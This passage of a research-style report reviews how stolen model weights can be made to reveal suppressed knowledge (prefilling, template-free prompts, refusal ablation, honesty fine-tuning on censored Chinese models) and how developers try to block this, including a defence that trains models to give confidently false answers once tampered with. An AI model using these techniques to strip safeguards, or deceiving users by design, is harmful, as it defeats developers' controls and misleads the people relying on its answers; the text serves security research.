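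In the laboratory's case, however, the model learns only the facts early in training. It is trained to withhold them later, through the kind of fine-tuning that these experiments used. A fact that recurs across hundreds of documents is also likely to be easier for the model to state than a word it inferred from 300 guessing games. Prefilling and text without a template would probably extract a good deal of the secret information from a model with ordinary non-disclosure training, and much less from one whose developer had trained specifically against those methods. Some Chinese open-weight models offer a more natural test, since their developers trained them to censor for the developers' own purposes, on subjects where outsiders can look up the answers.

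## What do politically censored open-weight models show?

Some Chinese developers have already done something close to the laboratory's plan. Their models learned about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests from ordinary text, and the developers then trained the models to avoid or misdescribe those subjects before publishing the weights.

The comparison only works if the censorship is in the weights. Many Chinese chatbots were known to censor their answers online, but filters in the web service could have caused this. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 kept its political censorship when people ran it on their own machines. They collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three non-Chinese models flagged as harmful. This step was necessary because an OpenAI model had also declined about 83% of the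 prompts in an earlier collection on sensitive Chinese topics, many of them for ordinary safety reasons.

Of R1's censored responses to the filtered questions, 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China and 2.7% were open refusals. R1's censorship is therefore closer to deflection and false answers than to the refusals in most of the fine-tuning and ablation experiments. Naseh and colleagues designed a bypass that worked on 97.86% of their samples.

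*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more keywords related to the question than the answer did. This suggests that R1 leaves out things it could say, but the evidence is weak, since reasoning that only restates the question would also contain its keywords.

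### Ninety questions with known answers

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) measured how much of the suppressed knowledge outsiders can recover. The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the COVID-19 outbreak. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and they kept the 100 questions with the lowest average accuracy. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them.

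The accuracy score gave a refusal 50 points out of 100 and a false answer close to zero, so the selection favoured questions that Qwen answered falsely over those it refused. The researchers wanted to study dishonesty, and they expected ablation to win easily on questions the model always refused.

To get the true answers, the researchers sampled 20 responses per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, and split the responses into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, including that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. Since models did the checking, a few facts may be wrong.

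The main tests used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Each model wrote ten responses per question under each method, and Gemini 3 Flash marked every fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted in each response. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten responses mentioned it than contradicted it. For example, the year 1996 counted as recovered if three responses stated it, two gave another year and five gave none.

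### What each method recovered

The table shows the share of facts each model recovered and the share it contradicted more often than it stated. The remaining facts never came up.

| Method | 32B: recovered | 32B: contradicted | 8B: recovered | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
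| Supplied opening for the answer | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Continuing the user's turn | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Plain text without the chat template | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Sixteen example answers before the question | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Activations steered towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
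| Fine-tuning on honesty data | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| *GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison* | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

For ablation, Casademunt and colleagues used versions of the two models that other people had edited and published, with light fine-tuning to repair the damage. The refusal direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, yet refusals of political questions fell from 6.4% to 0.8% of responses in the larger model and from 17.6% to 0.6% in the smaller one. In these models, an edit aimed at refusals of harmful requests also removed most political ones, which makes it somewhat more likely that a standard edit would affect a laboratory's confidentiality training too.

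But once the smaller model stopped refusing, the share of its responses that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%, presumably because it now gave false answers to some questions it used to decline.

Having the model continue the user's turn was among the best methods on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models, but on the censored models it recovered fewer facts than asking normally. The smaller Qwen model tended to stop after a few words. The larger one finished the user's message and then usually wrote a reply, which was almost always censored. Someone holding stolen weights therefore can't assume that a method will work on a commercial model because it works on planted secrets.

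Dropping the chat template worked much better. The researchers wrote the start of a document that criticised a censored system's answer and introduced a more objective one, then had the model continue it. Some continuations also included false claims, but as examples of what a censored system would say. The continuations were longer than the other responses, so they had more room to mention facts.

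The sixteen example answers were the model's own correct responses to questions about common misconceptions. Replacing them with random chat also helped noticeably, so much of the benefit may come from having earlier conversation in the context rather than from the honesty of the examples. The benefit shrank with more than sixteen examples.

A system prompt asking for accuracy barely changed the smaller model's recall but doubled its refusal rate to 35.4%, perhaps because a model can avoid saying anything false by refusing to answer.

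### Facts that were not in the training data

Fine-tuning on honesty data raised the smaller model's share of recovered facts from 26.5% to 73.2%, the result most relevant to a stolen model. In each training example, a model answered a question, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The user then asked whether the answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the model assessed it truthfully. The researchers trained a low-rank adapter on up to 5,000 of these examples, usually with a single GPU.

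None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the model facts such as when Li Hongzhi left China. Those facts must already have been in its weights. The model also couldn't have picked up a Western model's views from the examples, because Qwen3-32B wrote the assessments.

The same training brought the larger model to 77.3%. The gap between the two models shrank from 42 points to 4, which suggests that the smaller model's low initial score came mostly from suppressed knowledge rather than missing knowledge.

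Some of the recovered facts may be guesses. A model that had only become more willing to criticise the Chinese government could guess that police used force against protesters, though it would struggle to guess a year. The overall percentage combines both kinds of fact, so it doesn't show exactly how much specific detail the training recovered.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on training for honesty. Training on Alpaca, the set of ordinary questions and answers that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments, also made the Qwen models more truthful, though less than the best honesty data did. The benefit disappeared when Casademunt and colleagues replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that further training is not enough by itself to undo the censorship. The researchers suspect that the original answers taught the model non-Chinese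 values.

Someone holding the laboratory's weights could try this method without knowing the secret, because it uses general honesty data, which already exists. The fine-tuning studies instead used training data that contained the kind of answers the experimenters wanted. It is less clear whether honesty training would work as well on a trade secret, since a model can openly decline to discuss something and still be completely honest. Honesty training cut refusals to 0.9% in the smaller Qwen model, but only from 6.4% to 4.1% in the larger one, a change within the margin of error.

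### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues also tried the two best prompting methods on three much larger censored models. Because of the models' size, they left out fine-tuning and other methods that work directly with the weights. Each cell gives the share of facts recovered, then the share contradicted.

| Model | No special method | Plain text without the template | Sixteen example answers |
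|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% / 24.8% | 86.7% / 2.0% | 92.0% / 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% / 30.8% | 91.7% / 2.2% | 87.4% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% / 32.2% | 80.5% / 7.2% | 67.2% / 20.1% |

The models' size evidently did not protect the censored facts. Someone who had the models could extract most of these facts without changing any weights. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that the censorship training in these models may be weak.

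No method eliminated false answers in any of the five models. Plain text on DeepSeek-R1 came closest, with 5.6% of responses still contradicting at least one fact. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini was 3.9%, so R1's remaining contradictions may be little more than ordinary error. Far more false answers remained in the Qwen3 models. After honesty fine-tuning, 37.0% of responses from the smaller Qwen3 model still contained a contradiction.

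An online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* adds that three other Chinese model families, GLM, MiMo and Kimi, scored high on honesty without any special method, though Kimi showed some signs of censorship. The summary also reports that after answering a question in plain text, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often invented more examples of questions that a Chinese system would censor, many of them close to the ones in the test. A stolen model might similarly produce a list of the subjects its developer wanted it to avoid.

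### Telling true answers from false ones

A holder with no reference answers can treat the model's most frequent answer as good evidence only after removing most of the suppression, and has no direct way of checking whether that has happened. In Casademunt and colleagues' results with sixteen example answers, DeepSeek-R1's ten responses leaned towards the truth on 92.0% of facts and against it on 3.6%, so where they leaned either way, they were right about 96% of the time. For the smaller Qwen model with no special method, the same calculation gives 26.5 / (26.5 + 43.8), or about 38%, because training had made its false answers more consistent than its true ones.

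A censored model may be able to help identify its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its earlier answers as if another system had written them and asked whether they were accurate. The larger model identified 80.9% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the true ones. The smaller model identified 95.5% but wrongly flagged 29.0%. Averaging accuracy on true and false answers gives 86.3% for the larger model and 83.2% for the smaller, compared with 91.8% and 96.3% when GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

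The censorship evidently affected what these models wrote more than how they judged what they wrote. But the results depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked for a confession in the same conversation, the smaller model scored only 34.4%, which is worse than chance. They also excluded answers that mixed truth and falsehood if their scores for those answers disagreed, which made the test easier than the task a thief would face.

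### R1 1776 and the problem of supplied answers

The best-known attempt to remove this censorship provides much less evidence about hidden knowledge. The AI search company Perplexity trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions and released it as R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity trained R1 to answer questions on topics that China censors. Human experts identified about 300 such topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to find questions on them, which produced 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity obtained a factual answer with a chain of reasoning for each prompt, then fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. On 1,000 test prompts, human and AI judges rated none of the new model's responses as censored, whereas the original had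 censored its answers to about 85% of sensitive questions.

Removing the censorship hardly changed the model's general ability. Scores on most of the reported benchmarks moved by a few tenths of a point, and the score on a hard mathematics competition fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. Perplexity's documentation for the model, *R1 1776*, says that the retraining had no effect on core reasoning. This is evidence that someone with enough computing power can retrain a 671-billion-weight model on politically sensitive subjects without seriously damaging its other abilities.

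The test measured whether R1 1776's responses were evasive or censored, so it could not show whether R1 already knew the answers. Perplexity's training set contained an average of about 133 answers per topic, and the test covered similar topics. If R1 1776 gives a correct account of the Tiananmen protests, it may have recalled that account from R1's original training or learned it from Perplexity's answers.

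Training on half the topics and testing on the other half would have helped separate the two. Perplexity's documentation describes no such test. Casademunt and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping censored subjects out of the training data.

Perplexity's method requires the answers in advance, and a thief doesn't have them. In its own account, reproduced by Ollama, a site that distributes open-weight models, Perplexity calls gathering factual responses one of the project's biggest challenges. It has not disclosed exactly where it got them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

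### When the censorship came back

A model that has passed a test for censorship can start refusing political questions again after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 answered political questions at its original precision but refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government once quantised.

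Perplexity's own tests had missed this because they used the unquantised model, while its commercial service ran the quantised one. One of the company's engineers confirmed the mismatch, and Perplexity had fixed it by 8 April 2025.

Rounding may explain why the censorship returned. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.414, rounding to two decimal places erases the change, because both values become 0.41. If the censorship was removed through many small changes like this, coarse rounding could have erased enough of them to bring it back. Rager and colleagues did not show that this happened, but it would fit with other evidence that fine-tuning can reverse a behaviour with very small changes to the weights.

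This gives a laboratory little protection. A thief who quantised a stolen model to run it on cheaper hardware might find that it withholds some information again, but they could use the full-precision weights instead or repeat the fine-tuning. The finding matters more to anyone testing whether a behaviour is gone, because their result may apply only to the exact version they tested.

The method Rager and colleagues used to find these refusals would also help a thief who doesn't know which subjects the laboratory trained its model to protect. Their program writes the start of the model's answer so that the model continues with a list of sensitive topics. It then has the model write six requests about each topic, and records the topic as forbidden if at least half of them fail. It uses each forbidden topic to generate another list.

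On Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data, the program used 1,000 prompts to find 83% of the 36 topics in that data, only slightly more than the 77% found by asking directly. The difference mattered much more on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where asking directly failed to reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese government and the program found many of them.

DeepSeek-R1-70B also left its reasoning empty in 96% of refusals, which Rager and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised stock responses. But skipping the reasoning was not enough to cause a refusal. When they forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Starting the model's reasoning with a few words that claimed knowledge of the subject could lead it to give a detailed answer instead of refusing.

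These 70-billion-parameter models are a less natural test than the original R1. Their developers built them on Meta's Llama, which has no such censorship. Casademunt and colleagues left the DeepSeek version out of their study because it gave far fewer false answers than the full-sized R1.

### Is a training recipe like a censored event?

The model has seen the laboratory's recipes less often than political facts. Accounts of the Tiananmen protests appear in huge numbers of books, articles and web pages, in many languages, so a model may have learned the same fact in many wordings. That gives someone holding the weights many ways to reach it. The laboratory's reason for dropping web-forum text might appear in only two experiment notes. Casademunt and colleagues chose well-known aspects of each topic, so their recovery rates are weak evidence of how often such obscure facts could be recovered.

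Public text also contains both the official and the independent accounts of these events, and much writing about Chinese censorship itself. A model asked to continue a document in which an unbiased system corrects a censored one therefore has plenty of relevant material. But the laboratory's notes would not discuss a false recipe and the true one it conceals. A plain-text prompt might still draw out the recipe, but there may be no close equivalent of the prompt that worked so well on DeepSeek-R1.

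Casademunt and colleagues also chose the settings for each method using ten questions whose answers they knew. A thief could do this only with secrets that had already leaked.

A Chinese developer could remove many facts about Falun Gong from its training data, and loses little if its model becomes worse at using them. The laboratory, however, needs its model to draw on its recipes every day when giving advice, so facts that its researchers use often may be easier to extract than their rarity in the training data would suggest.

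The developers' aims differ too. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* notes that China requires AI developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values". A company can comply by controlling what its model tells ordinary users, and if it gives the weights away, it has little reason to spend money making the censorship hard to remove. The high recovery rates therefore come from models whose training probably wasn't designed to withstand someone who holds the weights. A laboratory that expected theft could train its model from the start to resist prefilling, plain-text prompts and fine-tuning.

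## Can the silence be made hard to remove?

A laboratory that expects theft can prepare its model for the attacks a thief is likely to try. Each defence below is designed to resist a particular attack, so a claim that one works means little without a description of the attack used to test it.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

The most direct preparation is to attack the model during its own training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. In each round, they fine-tune the current model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measure how far the safeguard has failed, and then adjust the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would do less damage. With $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the training lowers

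$$\lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term, averaged over the simulated attacks, is high when they succeed, and the second is high when the model has lost general ability. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result 64 steps later would take a great deal of computation, so TAR instead measures the slopes at the attacked weights and applies them to the original ones.

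A poor choice of $L_{\text{tamper}}$ can make the defence look better than it is. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, the loss was very high for the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens worked better, and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

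They used that objective to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from answering multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, mostly of 500 steps, the model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing. But its accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7% even before any attack. This version also stops the model from using the protected knowledge, which would be unacceptable to a laboratory that wants a research assistant.

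The version that protects refusals is closer to what the laboratory needs, and it helped much less. After five fine-tuning attacks, the defended model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The defended model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Hossain and colleagues later tested a TAR model that its developers had published. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from incorrectly formatted answers, but most came from wrong answers.

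TAR also held up less consistently against low-rank adapters and against some learning rates (step sizes) unlike those in its training. A thief would probably try adapters early, because they are among the attacks that need the least compute. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed some of these gaps by adding the missing attacks to the simulation, and they expect that developers can fix others the same way, but this only covers attacks that the developer has thought of.

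The laboratory would have one advantage over developers who defend against harmful requests. It knows its own recipes, so it can simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the true answers. A real thief doesn't have those answers, so the simulated attack could be harder to resist than a real one.

### Disrupting the activations behind an answer

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the activations that lead to a harmful answer. Suppose $h$ is the original model's activation while it processes harmful text, and $h'$ is the activation of the model in training. The training pushes

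$$\frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

towards zero, which puts the new activation at a right angle to the old one. Later layers then no longer receive the input from which they used to build the answer. The method doesn't depend on the model opening with a refusal, so in principle it should also help when someone supplies the first words.

Circuit breakers did badly against fine-tuning. In five attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues, the model with circuit breakers gave harmful answers to 84.8% of requests, more than the model with only ordinary refusal training.

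Circuit breakers did much better against ablation, though only on some models. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) removed a refusal direction from several defended models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the share of harmful answers after this attack from 85.1% to 1.1%. On Qwen3-8B, the share fell only from 90.7% to 77.6%, and on Gemma-2-9B it hardly changed. The researchers tried just three to five settings for each defence on the other models, so better tuning might help.

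The laboratory would have trouble deciding which activations to disrupt. A developer can disrupt the activations behind a model's answers about dangerous chemistry because it doesn't want those answers at all. But the laboratory's model needs its activations about forum text whenever it helps plan a run. Disrupting them only when the model is about to reveal the recipe would require training to separate revealing the recipe from giving advice based on it, and in many conversations one sentence does both.

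### Teaching refusal to survive ablation

A developer can ablate the refusal direction during training and teach the damaged model to refuse anyway. If $A(\theta)$ is the model with its refusal direction removed, the training lowers

$$-\log p_{A(\theta)}(\text{refusal} \mid q)$$

for harmful questions $q$. The model then has to base its refusals on something that survives the removal.

In a review of these defences, Young reports that one such method, ReFAT, cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. Another, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random during training and, according to Young, reduced attack success by about 95%.

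*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) takes a different approach, fine-tuning models on longer refusals so that the refusal signal is spread over many tokens rather than mostly in the first few words. After ablation, these models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, whereas refusal rates in ordinary models dropped by 70 to 80 percentage points. The defence lowered MMLU scores by only about 1%. All of the defended models lost some coherence after ablation, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with their other abilities.

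An extended refusal that explains why the laboratory's data choices are confidential reveals more about what there is to find than a short refusal does.

All these methods train against a particular way of estimating the direction. *INSEP* (2026) points out that they leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart in the activations. An attacker can therefore recover a usable direction by recomputing it on the defended model. INSEP's defence tries to make the two groups overlap along the direction between their averages, so that the estimate gets worse.

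But an attacker isn't limited to averages. *INSEP* describes an attack that matches both the average of each group's activations and their spread around it. This attack removes refusal in cases where matching only the averages leaves it recoverable. ARA, the method Young tested on newer models, doesn't estimate a direction.

### Giving the attacker a false direction

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal mechanism alone and add a decoy that misleads the attacker's calculation. They pick neurons that contribute little to the model, in the simplest version one in each targeted layer, and rewrite them to respond to harmful requests. Each neuron reads how far the activation extends along the true refusal direction, a number $a$, and writes a vector at a right angle to that direction, with a size proportional to

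$$\frac{\beta a^2}{1 + e^{-\beta a}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. For large positive $a$ this is close to $\beta a^2$, so doubling $a$ roughly quadruples the decoy. When $a$ is strongly negative, it is close to zero. The decoy is therefore much larger for requests that strongly activate refusal.

An attacker then estimates a direction that mixes refusal and decoy. If the decoy part is ten times as long as the refusal part, the estimated direction lies about 84 degrees away from true refusal. Removing it would leave a vector along the true refusal direction with 99.5% of its original length.

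The defence takes about two minutes on one GPU for each setting tried. The decoys' positions have to be optimised, because random decoys at right angles to refusal still allowed harmful answers to 72.3% of requests, compared with 1.8% for optimised ones.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested several defences against two stronger attacks. One used Heretic, the automated editing tool, and kept the most harmful result of 200 trials. The other removed a direction, estimated a new one on the damaged model and removed that too, repeating this for up to eight rounds. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model answered before any attack.

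| Defence | One direction removed | Best of 200 Heretic trials | Worst of up to 8 rounds | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not given | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

In the row for decoy directions, the 65% comes from a variant with eight groups of decoys, and the other figures come from the version with one group.

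ReFAT is the clearest example in the table of a defence that works mainly against the attack it was trained for. It nearly eliminates harmful answers under that attack, but does barely better than no defence under Heretic. It also refuses about four in ten harmless questions.

RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations during training, did best against Heretic, but it failed against repeated estimation, as the others did. It was also unreliable on other models. On Mistral-7B, removing a single direction still produced harmful answers to 81.0% of requests.

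Muhamed and colleagues did not let the attacker in these tests fine-tune the model, because they wanted to defend against the quick edits that most people use on public models. Someone who stole a laboratory's weights would have no reason to avoid fine-tuning.

### Why claims of durability shrink

Researchers who test their own defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Hossain and colleagues cite an observation by Casper and others that the best defences last only several hundred steps when independent researchers attack them. That is much better than the five steps that undid a Llama model's refusals in 2023, but several hundred steps still take little compute.

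Part of the gap comes from weak tests. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models and attacked the defended models with many settings. Four of the defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others seriously damaged the Llama models' abilities, and the attacks still restored most of the harmfulness. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

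The researchers then tuned two defences against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with harmful examples making up just 2% of the training data. The results improved a lot in some cases. With a defence called Booster, the harm score of Qwen3-8B after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But when they attacked the tuned models at full strength, every score was at least 0.82. Researchers who tested only the weak attack could therefore have truthfully reported a large success.

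Young cites work by Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) as showing that even minor changes to an attack's configuration can reverse a claim that a defense is durable. Other researchers have drawn the lesson that testers should design a new attack for each defended model, as a real attacker would.

A defence against one kind of attack may also fail to stop another. Young's review describes a test on versions of Llama-3.1-8B with defences against fine-tuning. The attacker instead used the best of 96 ablations, each at a single layer. This succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, depending on the defence, compared with 99% on the undefended model. The defences were not designed to stop ablation, so the result doesn't show that they fail against fine-tuning, but a thief can choose which attack to use.

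### One defence against many attempts

The laboratory must choose its defence before the theft, whereas the holder can keep attacking fresh copies of the weights. The holder can also wait for better methods, so the defence has to withstand future attacks as well as those already known.

As an illustration, suppose that each attempt to remove the silence has a 5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 96 attempts succeeds is

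$$1 - 0.95^{96} \approx 99.3\%.$$

To keep that chance below 5%, the laboratory would need each attempt to have less than about a 1 in 1,900 (0.053%) chance of success. Very few tests include enough attempts to distinguish a defence that fails once in 1,900 attempts from one that fails once in 200.

Real attempts are not independent. If 96 ablations all rely on a direction that the defence has hidden, they may all fail for the same reason, and the ninety-sixth adds almost nothing to the thief's chance of success. A thief therefore does better to vary the method than to repeat it. Consistent with this, 200 Heretic trials made almost no progress against RepBend.

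The calculation also assumes that the holder can recognise the successful attempt, which is much harder for secrets than for harmful requests. The laboratory could exploit this difficulty, which refusal-based defences don't use.

### False answers once the refusal is gone

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will remove refusal and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. The released model refuses as usual. After the attacker ablates its refusal direction, it answers confidently but gets something critical wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps.

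To do this, the training has to tie a behaviour to a state that the model is in only after an attack. With $A(\theta)$ again standing for the model under a simulated ablation, the first stage lowers

$$-\log p_{A(\theta)}(\text{false answer} \mid q) - \log p_{\theta}(\text{refusal} \mid q) + 2\,\text{KL}.$$

The first term trains the attacked model to give the false answer, and the second trains the intact model to keep refusing. The last term measures how far the intact model's predictions on harmless text have moved from those of the original model. In a second stage, Russinovich attacks the model, collects its answers, and trains it to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones.

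In a simpler experiment on Qwen3-14B, Russinovich checked that such a link is possible by training the model to write a harmless marker phrase while the simulated attack was on. The trained model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of responses before a real ablation and 99.98% after. A model that learned the phrase in the ordinary way wrote it in 78.31% of responses before ablation and 0.14% after.

Russinovich then trained eight models to falsify answers to chemical and biological requests that they normally refuse. A GPT-4.1 judge counted an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The defence met its targets on seven of the models, whose answers were fatally flawed 51% to 90% of the time after ablation. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for the same models without the defence. On Qwen3.5-9B, only 20.2% of answers were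 flawed, below the target.

These gains are probably overestimated. A human expert confirmed 85.7% of the judge's fatal verdicts in a sample, but found serious flaws in many answers the judge had passed. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit.

### Can the holder find the true answers?

Even a model that is usually wrong gives the right answer sometimes. A holder can ask the same question many times and take a vote on each detail. If the true value appears in 40% of responses and the false values are all different, the vote finds the truth. If one particular false value appears in 60%, the vote returns that value, and the holder has more confidence in it than before. (These percentages are invented.)

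Both patterns occurred in Russinovich's tests. The table shows the three models on which the voting test was valid. The last column gives the share of 24 requests for which a vote over 64 responses recovered every critical detail.

| Model | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with it | Fully recovered by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
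| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

In a larger test on Qwen3-14B, with 74 requests, the holder accepted an answer only when the vote was decisive. Of the 15 procedures accepted, 10 contained a false critical detail. The same rule on Qwen3.5-27B accepted 13 of 24, and all 13 were correct. If a model gives false answers half the time and those answers vary, someone who keeps asking can therefore recover nearly everything it was trained to withhold.

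Being able to check details helps the holder, but less than one might expect. On Qwen3-14B, Russinovich supplied a perfect checker that could confirm or reject any value the model proposed, and voting then recovered 41.7% of the procedures in full. The others were not fully recovered, mainly because the model never produced some of the true values. For 20 of 100 critical details, none of the 64 responses was right.

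When the attacked model reviewed its own answers, it flagged true and false details about equally often, so its reviews didn't help separate them. Casademunt and colleagues' censored models, by contrast, could identify most of their own false answers. But nobody had trained those models to produce lies that resist checking, so their results may understate how hard deliberate deception is to undo.

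Someone with labelled examples of true and false answers can do better. Given a flawed answer and a sound one, a simple classifier that read the model's activations picked out the flawed one about 97% of the time. It could filter out bad answers but not supply the missing facts. For trade secrets, whoever holds the weights would also need some confirmed secrets to train the classifier on.

### Can further training make the model honest again?

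Holders of the weights can also try to remove the false answers with further training. Russinovich tested this on Qwen3-14B, and the result depended on the information in the new training data.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying left 53% to 65% of its answers fatally flawed. The false answers scored well because they were detailed and direct, and the reward did not measure whether they were true.

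Fine-tuning on correct but harmless examples appeared to work better, but it made the model's answers vaguer rather than more accurate. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83.4% to 60.3% after 300 steps and to 42.4% after 3,000. The model still stated only about 16% of the critical details correctly, the same as before the fine-tuning, while the undefended model stated about 52%.

Data that contained the relevant facts worked much better. Russinovich took 100 hazardous questions, collected answers to them from another family's public model, which had its refusals removed, and fine-tuned the defended model on those answers. Flawed answers fell to 29.5%, and the share of correct details rose to 38%. Fine-tuning on deliberately false answers repaired nothing.

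False answers suit trade secrets better than the dangerous knowledge on which Russinovich tested them, because a thief has no outside model to copy the secrets from. Public models contain a fair amount of chemistry, but not the laboratory's reason for dropping its forum text. Former employees are the closest thing to an outside source, and their knowledge would help with only some recipes.

### Ways around the false answers

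The main weakness is that the false answers appear only after someone has altered the weights. When Russinovich left the weights alone and used prompts to stop the defended model from refusing, it refused 1.7% of requests, and 18.6% of its answers were flawed. That was about the same as for the original model. The defence is designed this way because a model that gave false answers with unaltered weights would mislead ordinary users.

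This is a serious gap for the laboratory, because someone with the stolen weights can supply the opening words of a response or drop the chat template without changing any weights. Russinovich did not test those methods, but there is little reason to expect them to trigger the false answers. The laboratory would need to train the model separately against prompting, and any prompt that got past that training could reveal the true recipe. The training plans that an unaltered copy writes could also reveal it.

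An attacker could also defeat the defence with an earlier copy of the model. Russinovich assumes the attacker has never had access to the version from before the training in deception. A laboratory keeps many saved versions of a model, and a thief who stole one might steal others. The laboratory would have to delete the undefended versions or guard them better than the finished one.

### The cost to the laboratory's own staff

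Training the model to give everyone the same false recipe would be easier, but one of the laboratory's own researchers might then base an expensive training run on that recipe. Training the model to lie only when it is attacked is meant to avoid this.

In Russinovich's tests, the falsehoods mostly stayed within the subjects the models were trained to falsify, but not completely. On questions about ordinary laboratory procedures, with no attack, seven defended models gave the right value about one percentage point less often on average. The worst affected was gpt-oss-20b, which gave specific wrong values about 5 percentage points more often. After ablation, a Qwen model trained to falsify chemical and biological procedures also gave flawed answers to other kinds of harmful procedural requests.

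Such spreading would do more damage in the laboratory's case, because the false answers would concern training data and recipes, which its researchers ask about every day. Most people who use a chat model never ask it about dangerous chemistry, so small errors near that subject affect few of them.

Routine updates are another risk. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and an update might move the model partway towards the state in which it starts to lie, though nobody seems to have tested this. The laboratory could check by asking the model questions with known answers after each update. This is easy for written recipes and harder for judgements about which experiment to run next.

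Russinovich argues that anyone who releases such a model should warn users that altered versions may state falsehoods with confidence. The laboratory should give its staff a similar warning. That warning might leak along with the weights, but it would be of little use to the thief, because someone who knows that many of the answers are false, but not which ones, has reason to doubt the true ones as well.

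## Would it be better to take the knowledge out?

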